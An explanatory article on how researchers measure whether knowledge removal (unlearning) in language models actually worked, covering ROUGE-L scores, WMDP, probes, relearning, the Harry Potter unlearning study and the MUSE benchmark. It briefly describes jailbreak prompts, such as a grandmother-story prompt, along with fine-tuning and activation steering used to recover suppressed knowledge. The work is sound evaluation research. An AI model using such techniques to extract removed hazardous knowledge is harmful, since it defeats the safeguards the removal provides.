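# Measuring retained capability rather than retained text after knowledge removal

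## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Its knowledge of a subject is spread through its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can look through them and find where a given fact is stored. Developers who need a model not to know a subject can keep the material out of the training data, or they can change the weights of a model that has already learned it so that the model behaves as if it never had. Researchers call the second method unlearning.

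Knowledge removal is hard to check because a model that no longer recites a text may still answer questions about it, draw conclusions from it or use it to solve problems. The most common unlearning scores do not measure this retained capability, which is what a model can still do in the removed subject, whether or not direct questions reveal it.

### Reasons and routes

Privacy was the first reason for removing knowledge from trained models. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still in dispute. Destroying a whole model because one person asked would be extreme, so researchers looked for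 a way to remove one person's contribution and leave the rest.

Copyright later became another reason to remove knowledge. Authors and newspapers have sued AI developers over training on their work, and a rights holder may only want a model to stop reproducing a song or a book. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) note in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that a rights holder usually does not know which documents, quotations or near-copies in the training data are responsible. In their experiments, unlearning a well-chosen set of texts almost completely stopped the model from reproducing the requested passages, but also made it worse on material nobody had complained about.

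The third worry is misuse: a model might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system.

The reason for removing knowledge determines what the model must lose. Copyright protects a novel's wording but not the facts in it, so a novelist may be satisfied once the model can no longer reproduce the text, even if it can still summarize the plot. The wording hardly matters when the knowledge is hazardous, because the concern is what the model can still do.

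Keeping the material out of the training data is the cleaner approach, since a text cannot have shaped the weights of a model that was not trained on it. For an existing model, though, this means retraining from scratch, which is enormously expensive. It also does not guarantee what the model will output. Bogen and colleagues mention CommonCanvas, an image model whose makers left out unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw the character because it learned him from people's personal photographs.

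Unlearning takes less compute than retraining from scratch, and most methods belong to a few families. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent instead makes the forget set, the material the model is meant to lose, less probable. It is often combined with normal training on a retain set of material to keep. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent alone soon reduces a model's output to gibberish, because it keeps changing the weights just as strongly for examples the model has already lost.

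Negative preference optimization (NPO), an alternative to gradient ascent, adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats every forget-set answer as a rejected one. Differentiating its objective gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), where *r* is the probability the current model gives the answer divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a fixed positive number. This factor starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, which shrinks the step.

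RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) targets a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to disturb the activations on the target subject, so that later stages of the model can make little use of them, while keeping the activations on other text nearly unchanged. Other methods train a model to reply that it does not know, or to give a substitute answer.

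### Scores that compare strings

The most literal check is verbatim extraction. It tests for verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce training text word for word or nearly so. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of unlearning tests built on news articles and the Harry Potter books. One of its tests gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares the model's continuation with the real one.

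A second measure is the likelihood of the original text, which is the probability the model gives to the exact answer it learned, given the question. Long answers tend to be less probable than short ones, because each additional token (a word or piece of a word) multiplies the total by another probability below one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors, corrects for this by taking the *n*th root of the probability, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. If a model gives each of six tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.53, and the corrected figure is 0.9.

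The third measure, ROUGE-L, is probably the most widely used. It is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Confess What You Know* (2026) defines ROUGE-L recall as how much of the reference answer the model's answer recovers in this way. On the forget set, researchers usually count a lower score as better forgetting.

Suppose the reference answer is "The author was born in Oslo", which has six words.

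| Reply | Correct? | Reference words shared in order | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author was born in Oslo | yes | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Her birthplace is Oslo | yes | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| The author was born in Bergen | no | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| I don't know | no answer | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

By these scores, the reply that reveals the birthplace looks like nearly complete forgetting, and the reply that gets it wrong looks like a failure to forget. This is because "Oslo", the only word that carries the fact, counts as much as "the". Lee and colleagues use a variant, the F1 score, which also takes into account how much of the model's own reply matches. It does not help here, since the correct reply gets 0.20 and the false one still gets 0.83.

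After unlearning, a model can stop producing the original text of an answer but still state the fact it contained. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied NPO to a model that had learned about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then asked what language one of them usually writes in. The original answer was a full sentence saying that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model replied "She mainly writes in English." ROUGE-L had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20 and the likelihood of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave the correct language.

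One explanation for why a model can stop producing a text but keep the knowledge in it is that the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one. If training makes one wording less likely, others must become more likely, and the largest gains tend to go to replies that were already likely, which are often paraphrases. If this is right, the mismatch between suppressed text and retained knowledge is more than an occasional accident of scoring. A method that lowers the probability of a particular string will do well on measures of that string, but some of that probability will move to other wordings of the same fact.

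The scores can also fall because the model no longer gives coherent answers. In the same experiments, a model trained with gradient ascent answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always". All its forgetting scores were about zero, nominally a perfect result.

String measures are still useful. If a publisher complains that a model prints pages of a novel, the overlap between the output and the novel comes close to measuring the problem. In *Position*, a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) likewise object to such scores only when they are the sole evidence that training influence is gone.

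### Asking for the knowledge

In a capability test, the tester asks the model questions that appear nowhere in the forget set but whose answers depend on the removed fact. For the author born in Oslo, a new question might be which country she comes from. An inference question might be whether she was born further north than a colleague from Rome. To test problem solving, the tester could say that the author is going back to her birthplace for a week in January and ask what she should pack. A sensible list would not contain the word "Oslo", and its ROUGE-L score against the original answer would be close to zero.

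Yoon and colleagues give a larger example. A developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model might then fail every problem in that collection and still be much better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on the solutions. Only problems from outside the collection would reveal this. The researchers call such an ability a derived capability, and they want benchmarks to include held-out tasks that test for it.

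It is hard to decide how far a removal should reach. A developer asked to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France must also decide whether the model should lose the statement that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a policy choice that no amount of training data can settle. A tester who asks about the consequences of a fact is therefore assuming an answer, and two testers may reasonably disagree about whether the same model has failed.

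Free-form answers are also hard to grade because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Many capability tests therefore use multiple choice, where the grader only has to check whether the model picked the correct option, such as "Oslo". With four options, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average, so that is the baseline for judging results. A model that knows half the answers and guesses at random on the rest scores 62.5% on average, so the raw percentage overstates what it knows.

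The best-known test of this kind for hazardous subjects is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from the same paper as RMU. Li and colleagues published it with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security (a preprint version gives 4,157). It is meant to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to serve as a benchmark for unlearning methods. It is a proxy because academics and technical consultants wrote questions on knowledge close to the dangerous material and removed anything they judged sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the background it would need to help with misuse, but a model with a high score might still be unable to combine what it knows in order to help.

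RMU did well on this test. It lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, the model also suffered an unintended loss of knowledge in introductory virology and computer security, which is barely visible in the MMLU average.

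Scores near 25% show that the model can no longer pick out the right option when asked in this format, but not why. RMU disturbs the model's internal activity on this sort of text, so the score would fall whether the knowledge had been removed from the weights or was still there but the model couldn't use it when answering questions normally.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression keeps knowledge out of a model's ordinary answers but leaves it in the weights, while removal eliminates it from the weights. Someone who only types questions and reads replies may see no difference, but the distinction matters a great deal to anyone who can alter the model or who has promised a regulator that the data is gone. Bogen and colleagues observe that most unlearning methods for generative models aim at suppression, and that these methods arguably have little to do with unlearning in the original sense.

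*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on harmless facts, using the TOFU author biographies extended to five languages. Unlearning left the early layers, where the languages share a common representation, largely intact. It mostly changed the later layers, which turn this representation into words. Shifting the models' internal activity in one fixed direction as they answered, with no further training, brought back 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. A single direction is too simple to contain a set of separate biographies, so the facts must still have been in the weights.

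The line between the two is not always this sharp. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey covering work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe an intermediate level, where internal traces of the material are weaker but still present and partial recovery remains possible. They found no method in the families they reviewed that achieves full removal.

To judge whether knowledge has been completely removed from a model, researchers need to compare it with a reference model, one that never saw the removed material. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that, given an exact list of the data to delete, produce a model nearly indistinguishable from the reference model. Most researchers use the term more loosely.

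Under this comparison, zero is the wrong target score. A reference model that was never trained on text about the author may still guess "The author was born in London" and get a ROUGE-L recall of 0.83. If the question mentions that she is Norwegian, the model may well guess Oslo. A model that refuses every question about her can score zero, but it behaves quite differently from the reference model. Similarly, if the reference model can solve a kind of problem, the same capability in an unlearned model is not evidence that it retains anything from the forget set.

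A true reference for a large model is usually too expensive to train. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing authors, so that facts about them could enter a model only through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. They made a reference by fine-tuning another copy of the model with the relevant authors left out. Where no similar approach is possible, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available stand-in, such as a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from before the material entered training.

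Even with a true reference model, somebody has to decide what counts as the material to remove. A developer could drop every copyrighted picture of Spiderman but keep photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, as Bogen and colleagues point out, and the resulting model would still learn what he looks like. A fact may also appear in documents that nobody asked to delete. The reference model will then learn it from those documents, and a correctly unlearned model should retain it.

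### Looking behind the answers

If researchers cannot tell from ordinary questions whether knowledge was suppressed or removed, they have to use elicitation, which means any procedure intended to bring out the most a model can do. It can be as simple as a better prompt, but two of the stronger tools require access to the model's internals.

The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a model's internal activations. The researcher runs the model on a set of questions, records the activations, and trains the classifier to predict the right answers from them. The researcher has to hold some questions out for testing, because a classifier can memorize the answers it is trained on. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. On models unlearned with RMU, the probes did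 only slightly better than chance at every layer, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge.

That conclusion was too strong. Their probes were linear, so they could only add up activations with fixed weights, and the result rules out only one simple way of reading the answers. Shankar and colleagues report that researchers with full access to an unlearned model later restored its score on the benchmark's biology questions to its level before unlearning. A probe that succeeds on new questions is good evidence that the information is present in some form, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is gone.

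The second tool is the relearning test, in which the researcher fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little data from the removed subject and measures how much of the knowledge returns. This training may bring back far more than the data contained if unlearning only suppressed the knowledge. If the knowledge is gone from the weights, the model has to learn the subject from scratch and should do so no faster than a reference model given the same data.

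Tests of retained knowledge that involve fine-tuning should use held-out facts, which are removed facts that the researcher keeps out of the relearning data. If the researcher fine-tunes the model on a sentence saying that the author was born in Oslo, a correct answer about her birthplace doesn't show that the model had retained it. The researcher could instead fine-tune the model on the author's book titles and prizes and then ask for her birthplace. Those facts should not reveal the answer, and a reference model with the same fine-tuning shows how often a guess would be correct.

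For some years hardly anyone ran such tests. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tabulated how 17 earlier papers had checked their results. Two looked for the knowledge in the model's internal activity, one tested the model on a different task in the same subject, and one tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

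## The Harry Potter model and eight tests of what it forgot

Lynch and colleagues followed their survey with eight tests of their own, all on one model. Two Microsoft researchers had released the model in 2023 after trying to make it forget the Harry Potter books.

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) started from the chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Meta had used more than 184,000 hours of processor time to train it. Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning took about one hour, and they concluded that it had effectively erased the model's ability "to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content".

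### Building the replacement text

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to train the model to predict, at each point in the text, the word that a model never trained on the books would predict. The obvious method, gradient ascent, penalizes the model for predicting the actual next word, but most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalizing that word mainly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the top prediction.

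They had no such model, so they approximated its predictions. They gave passages from the books to GPT-4, a stronger model, and asked it to list the distinctive names and expressions with a neutral substitute for each. This produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms, in which "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They then swapped the substitutes into the text and ran the original Llama 2 on the result. Llama 2 is likely to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic", but much less likely to do so when an ordinary name replaces "Harry Potter".

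Swapping names was not quite enough. With that step alone, they could match their final forgetting score only by giving up more of the model's general ability. They therefore trained a second copy of Llama 2 further on the books, so that it leaned even more heavily towards Harry Potter, and used it to find the words to avoid. For each possible next token, let *t* be the original model's raw score on the altered passage and *r* the second copy's raw score on the real one. The corrected score is

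*t* − 5 × max(0, *r* − *t*).

Suppose "magic" has *t* = 3 and *r* = 5, while "art" has *t* = 2 and *r* = 1. "Magic" drops to −7 and "art" stays at 2, so "art" becomes the replacement.

Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the real text of the books, with the replacement words as the targets. The input still contains "Harry Potter", but the model learns to continue the text as if that were an ordinary name. Eldan and Russinovich described the aim as breaking the link between Harry Potter and magic. Over 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, and that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

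In a sentence where Harry introduces himself, the substitution would also teach the model to write that Harry's name is Jon. Eldan and Russinovich reduced this problem by leaving repeated names out of the training and lowering the scores of substitutes that had already come up. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed it more systematically by averaging the predictions over several substitute names and then changing the substitute back to the original name. They found that averaging also made the unlearned model invent fewer facts.

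### The Familiarity score

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich took 300 random passages from the books and had GPT-4 turn each into the beginning of a sentence for the model to complete. In one example, Harry goes back to class and sees "his best friends". The original model continued with Ron and Hermione, and the unlearned model with Sarah and Emily.

GPT-4 then graded each completion, counting only references that were not already in the prompt. A name or detail unique to Harry Potter earns 1 point. Something typical of the books but not unique to them, such as a wizard, earns 0.2 if the prompt did not hint at it. Lucky guesses and everything else earn nothing. The average over all completions is the Familiarity score.

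The score based on the model's completions fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Over 300 prompts, that is equivalent to going from 87 completions with a detail unique to Harry Potter to two. A second score, based on the probability of Harry Potter words after 30 of the prompts, fell from 0.244 to 0.006. General ability changed little, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, going from 57.7% to 55.7%.

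Grading of this kind requires judgment. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) includes in its grader instructions a completion in which a boy called Jack sits between his friends Ron and Lily. "Lily" gets no credit because the name is too common, even though it is also the name of Harry's mother. Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4 unreliable enough as a grader that they also read their final model's completions themselves.

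Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts, though it placed the school in a "Harry Hex" series. They regarded these leaks as the sort of knowledge one could get from Wikipedia. They also warned that prompt-based tests could miss knowledge that a more determined questioner would find, and they publicly invited others to try to recover what they had erased.

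Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked for places where the unlearning might have failed. From 1,000 questions written by GPT-4, they picked 103 for which the original and unlearned models gave similar probabilities to the least expected words, and sampled 20 answers to each. The unlearned model correctly named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog. It also gave the correct use of the spell "Alohomora", unlocking doors, but attributed it to a "Magic for Good" series by another writer. Some of the other correct answers are weaker evidence of retained knowledge, since a model that had never seen the books might well guess that a dragon guards treasure. Because the questions were chosen to expose failures, the results don't show how often the model fails on ordinary ones.

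In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) ran an even simpler check, with only about a dozen prompts. When asked twice what a muggle is, the model first mentioned a "harry harris series". The second time, it correctly defined a muggle as a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books, but credited the books to Terry Pratchett.

### Five tests of output

Lynch and colleagues first remeasured Familiarity. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original, which puts the original at roughly 0.4. Both scores are higher than Eldan and Russinovich's, perhaps because the setup or the version of GPT-4 used for grading differed. It is therefore safer to compare models within an experiment than across papers. Five of the eight tests then examined what the model writes when the tester changes the prompt or the task.

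**Other languages.** GPT-4 translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Familiarity dropped sharply for both models, and the unlearned model still scored lower than the original. This suggests the unlearning carried over from English, but Llama 2 did so poorly in these languages that there was little knowledge to find in either model.

**Jailbreak prompts.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's training. Lynch and colleagues used two mild ones. In the first, they told the model that it knew everything about Harry Potter, and in the second, they asked for help remembering books that a grandmother used to read aloud. The unlearned model's Familiarity rose modestly, both in absolute terms and relative to the original model's.

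**Reminders in the prompt.** The researchers put the opening lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, before each prompt. The added text again raised the unlearned model's score and narrowed the gap. The researchers tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the longer one mentions Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Voldemort, so a model could pick up some of the vocabulary from it.

**A simple instruction.** Unlearning is hardly worth doing if telling the original model to pretend ignorance works just as well. Lynch and colleagues told Llama 2 to act as though it knew nothing about Harry Potter, or to answer at random to hide its knowledge from copyright lawyers. Its Familiarity score fell, but not as far as the unlearned model's, which counts in favour of Eldan and Russinovich's method.

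**Trivia.** The last output test replaced Familiarity with 1,239 trivia questions that GPT-4 helped write. In one version, the model wrote a short answer and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong. In the other, the model chose between two options by replying "A" or "B". There were easy and hard sets of wrong options, and the hard ones were more plausible and closer to the books. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short answers. The original still did better on the two-option questions, but its lead was much smaller than on Familiarity.

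The trivia result is the most damaging of the five, because a 77% drop on one measure and no drop on another can't both be accurate measures of how much the model had forgotten.

The evidence from modified prompts is weaker. All five of the researchers behind the eight tests also worked on Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, which repeated several of the Familiarity tests and gives exact scores:

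| Prompt | Original Llama 2 | Unlearned model | Unlearned as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.533 | 0.044 | 8% |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 6% |
| Jailbreak (the grandmother story) | 0.463 | 0.059 | 13% |
| With a long summary | 0.575 | 0.071 | 12% |
| With the opening lines of the first book | 0.705 | 0.037 | 5% |

The jailbreak and the summary again brought out more knowledge, but even their best score is equivalent to only about seven revealing completions in a hundred. Contrary to the earlier result, the opening lines helped the original model but not the unlearned one. Spanish raised the original model's score, whereas Lynch and colleagues had seen it fall. Their first finding, that a tester can extract more than the baseline amount of knowledge, therefore holds for only some prompts.

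### Reading the answers from inside

Lynch and colleagues then tried to read the answers to the two-option trivia questions from the model's internal activity. They trained a probe at each layer on the activity at the last token of the question, and did the same for the original model.

The researchers used ordinary linear probes, trained on labelled answers, and a second kind that learns without labels by searching for a pattern in which the two possible answers to a question are opposites. The second kind can separate right answers from wrong ones without showing which group is which, so they used the labels afterwards to identify the right answers.

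On the easy questions, labelled probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and on both they were more accurate than the original model's own answers. On the hard questions, they were somewhat less accurate on the unlearned model than on the original, but still more accurate than the original's answers. Unlabelled probes were about equally accurate on the two models for easy questions, though their accuracy varied widely between layers. On hard questions, they barely matched the models' answers.

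The researchers concluded that the two models represent the knowledge comparably. The hard questions are better evidence for this than the easy ones, even though they show a small gap between the models. The wrong answers in the easy questions were less plausible and less related to Harry Potter, so a probe could have ruled out many of them without any knowledge of the books. Probing a model that was not trained on the books would have shown how many, but there was no such model to test. Later studies have examined the internals of many more unlearned models.

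### Relearning from the first three books

For the relearning test, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on short excerpts from the first three books, once with 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) and once with 8,000 (about 10%). They then measured Familiarity on prompts from all seven books.

After training on 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model scored almost as high as the original Llama 2 did before any extra training. It scored lower than a copy of Llama 2 given the same fine-tuning, so the unlearning still made some difference.

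It is hard to say how much of this was old knowledge coming back. The test prompts covered the whole series, but the researchers had neither held-out facts nor a reference model. The excerpts are also full of words that raise the test score. A model just trained on thousands of sentences about Ron, Hermione and Hogwarts may mention them more often without having recovered any facts from the later books. Later experiments on Harry Potter material took up this problem.

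### Damage to related subjects

Eldan and Russinovich had checked general ability with broad benchmarks, which contain few questions on topics close to Harry Potter. They wrote that the method might also remove what the model had learned from the Wikipedia article on the books, and they assumed that a little fine-tuning on related material would restore it.

To look for such losses, Lynch and colleagues wrote about 50 prompts for each of five related subjects: English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, the making of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. They graded the completions with a version of the Familiarity score adapted to each subject. The unlearned model scored below the original in four of the five. The researchers singled out the losses in English mythology and film production.

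Whether a loss counts as damage depends on what the developer wanted to remove. A rights holder might welcome the loss of knowledge about how the films were made, but nobody was trying to remove English mythology. The sets are also small, so a single completion can change a score by 0.02.

The researchers measured the losses in this test with the same kind of score that had exaggerated the forgetting of Harry Potter. A model that has learned to predict plain words in fantasy-like passages would score lower on Tolkien too, even if it could still answer every question about him. So the result is good evidence that the model behaves differently on related subjects, but weaker evidence that it has lost knowledge of them.

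### Why Familiarity was so low

Eldan and Russinovich's Familiarity test closely resembles their model's training, in which it read passages from the books and learned to continue them with neutral words. In the test, the model continues sentences written in the style of the books, and the score measures how often it uses Harry Potter words. We would expect a large drop in this score if the training worked at all, whether or not the model retained the underlying facts.

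Trivia questions look different from the training text, and many can be answered without the vocabulary that the model was trained to avoid. The model only has to write "A" or "B" to choose an option. Its "Alohomora" answer gave the wrong series and author but still described the spell's effect correctly, which shows how a fact can survive when the words around it change. Lynch and colleagues offered much the same explanation for the gap between the two measures. Probes don't depend on the model's choice of words.

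The familiarity score also doesn't measure whether a completion is true. If a model wrote that Dumbledore was Ron's brother, it would get the full point, because the grader looks for names and details from the books. Many prompts have no correct answer. For example, when prompted for what happened when Ron accidentally cast a spell, the original model wrote that Hermione shrank, and the unlearned model wrote that a portal opened in the living room.

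Lynch and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word, which can also hide knowledge that a different prompt could bring out. A Harry Potter word that falls from first place to second disappears from the completions, although it may still be quite likely. In Eldan and Russinovich's figures, a prompt about the scar on someone's body during a class on the Dark Arts originally led to "forehead" with near certainty. After unlearning, "hand" had a probability of 62%, but the first part of "forehead" still had 19%. A reminder or a change of wording may be enough to make such a word the most probable again.

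A score computed only from Harry Potter prompts could not have detected a change in the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as *The Lord of the Rings*.

### One model and a famous subject

Lynch and colleagues ran their eight tests on one model, made with one method. Eldan and Russinovich had also tried the method on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and reported similar results, but Lynch and colleagues did not test that model. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) applied the method to three more models and to a second subject, United States senators. The second subject matters because the method works by replacing words, and Harry Potter is unusually convenient for that. Eldan and Russinovich doubted whether the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace and consists more of ideas.

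The books' fame causes a deeper problem, because people have also written about Harry Potter in reviews, encyclopedias, fan sites and news stories. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* uses the task of finding every reference to him in a trillion tokens as an example of how hard it can be to decide what to remove. Eldan and Russinovich's forget set combined the 2.1 million tokens of the books with about a million tokens of artificial discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. But they could not see Meta's training data, and they suspected that the leaks came from material they had not covered.

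Even a model that had never seen the novels might know that Harry's owl is called Hedwig. Lynch and colleagues compared the unlearned model with the original and showed that it could still answer trivia, which refutes the claim that it could no longer recall Harry Potter content. To know how much of that ability should have disappeared, they would have needed a reference model trained without the novels.

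Training a reference model without the books is feasible at a smaller scale. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes two models with a billion weights each, one trained on web text and all seven Harry Potter books, the other on the same web text alone. The second can serve as the reference for removing only the books from the first.

### Which tests survived

Sheshadri and colleagues used the same translated prompts, jailbreak and reminders to judge a new training method. It lowered Familiarity to between 0.012 and 0.039 under those conditions. The model scored 43.9% on MMLU, an exam of academic subjects, compared with 46.3% for the ordinary unlearned model. But for Harry Potter they dropped the trivia questions and the probes, the two tests that had shown how little Familiarity revealed about retained knowledge. The lower Familiarity scores may mean that more knowledge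 was gone, or only that the model was better at avoiding the names.

Fine-tuning and altered prompts have become the most common additions to plain questioning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that lost abilities came back when filler text was added before the questions or the model was fine-tuned on harmless data. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) treats changes to the model and changes to its input as two main types of attack on unlearning, but notes that most basic evaluations still rely on multiple choice. *CALIBURN* (2026) also uses Harry Potter as its subject, and one of its tests is a role-play prompt that discourages the model from refusing or being vague.

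Researchers still use probes alongside tests of output. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) applied both to eight unlearning techniques and found that knowledge was generally not hidden by the format of the models' answers. The large gap between completions and trivia may therefore be partly specific to Eldan and Russinovich's method.

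Later work, such as that of Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, has expanded the language test into full multilingual experiments. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes a more demanding version of the trivia test, with 300 questions on the Harry Potter books that require the model to combine facts, for instance to work out what Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common (both are owls).

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) had models unlearn the Harry Potter books in several stages. Because the books overlap so much, each stage also affected the material to be unlearned in the next. With older methods, the damage built up until the models lost much of their general usefulness.

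## News articles and fictional authors: forgetting scores and retained knowledge

The tests on the Harry Potter model lacked a reference model. MUSE and TOFU, two benchmarks still used in 2026, have one because researchers add the knowledge by fine-tuning and can fine-tune a second copy without the forget set. However, facts learned through fine-tuning may behave differently from facts learned in a model's original training.

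### Two scores for the same articles

For the news half of MUSE, Lee and colleagues took BBC articles that were too recent to be in Llama 2's original training data and split them at random into a forget set and a retain set. In the books half, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set consists of fan-wiki pages about it. The starting model for this half had not been trained on the novels.

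VerbMem is the score for the verbatim extraction test described earlier. It is the average ROUGE-L F1 score between the model's continuations of forget-set passages and the true continuations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

KnowMem measures whether the model can answer questions about the same material. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 an excerpt and had it write a question that only the excerpt could answer, with a short phrase copied from the excerpt as the answer. They discarded any question whose answer did not appear in the excerpt. One answer is "The SNP's new treasurer", the post that a member of parliament had just taken up. KnowMem is the average ROUGE-L F1 score between the model's answers and the copied phrases. The same score on retain-set questions shows how much unlearning damaged other knowledge.

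Short answers reduce the problem with ROUGE-L shown by the Oslo example, because they contain little besides the fact. But they make the score sensitive to extra words. If the answer is "69%", a model scores 1 for replying "69%" but only 0.5 for "It was 69%". KnowMem also tests only recall of single phrases, so a model with a low score might still be able to reason with what it read.

These are some of the results:

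| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem, forget set | KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News:** before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| **Books:** before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Reference model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Harry Potter method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

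The reference model scores 33.1 on news articles it wasn't trained on. Some answers are easy to guess, and because the split was random, an article in the retain set may cover the same story as one in the forget set.

Lee and colleagues concluded that most methods are effective against both kinds of memorization, but their results for knowledge are less favourable. After NPO with retain-set training, the model reproduced far less of the news text than the reference model did, yet it still answered most of the questions it could answer before. Its KnowMem score has a 95% confidence interval of 47.5 to 61.5, compared with 26.8 to 39.5 for the reference model, a gap too large to be chance. Four of the eight methods brought KnowMem on the news articles down to the reference level, but two of them lost about half of their score on the retain set and the other two lost all of it.

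The last row shows results for a version of Eldan and Russinovich's method on the books it was designed for. VerbMem fell almost to the reference level, while KnowMem barely changed. Lynch and colleagues had found the same pattern with trivia questions, but here comparison with a reference model confirms that the remaining knowledge is more than guesswork. However, Lee and colleagues tested only part of the method. Their version adjusts the model's word probabilities as it writes, but doesn't substitute names or fine-tune the model on replacement text.

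*GROM* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method that needs no fine-tuning, still reports both scores.

### Knowledge that came back after unrelated training

Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, tried to lower KnowMem on the news articles without the usual damage. The mean teacher method keeps a second copy of the model that slowly follows the first, and penalizes the first when its predictions on ordinary web text differ from the second's. To make the model forget, Klochkov minimized −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the next token of the forget set. This multiplies the gradient-ascent step by *p* / (1 − *p*), so training pushes hardest on the tokens the model predicts with the most confidence. The multiplier is 9 when *p* is 0.9 and about 0.1 when *p* is 0.1.

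One version of the method lowered KnowMem sharply on the forget set and only slightly on the retain set, so it seemed to succeed. But accuracy on MMLU, the exam of academic subjects, also fell, and some of the model's answers became garbled. To repair its ability to answer questions, Klochkov fine-tuned the unlearned model on a public dataset of general instructions and replies, which was unlikely to contain any of the news articles.

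| Score | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After instruction training | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbMem | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| KnowMem, forget set | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 | 33.1 |
| KnowMem, retain set | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| MMLU | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | not reported |

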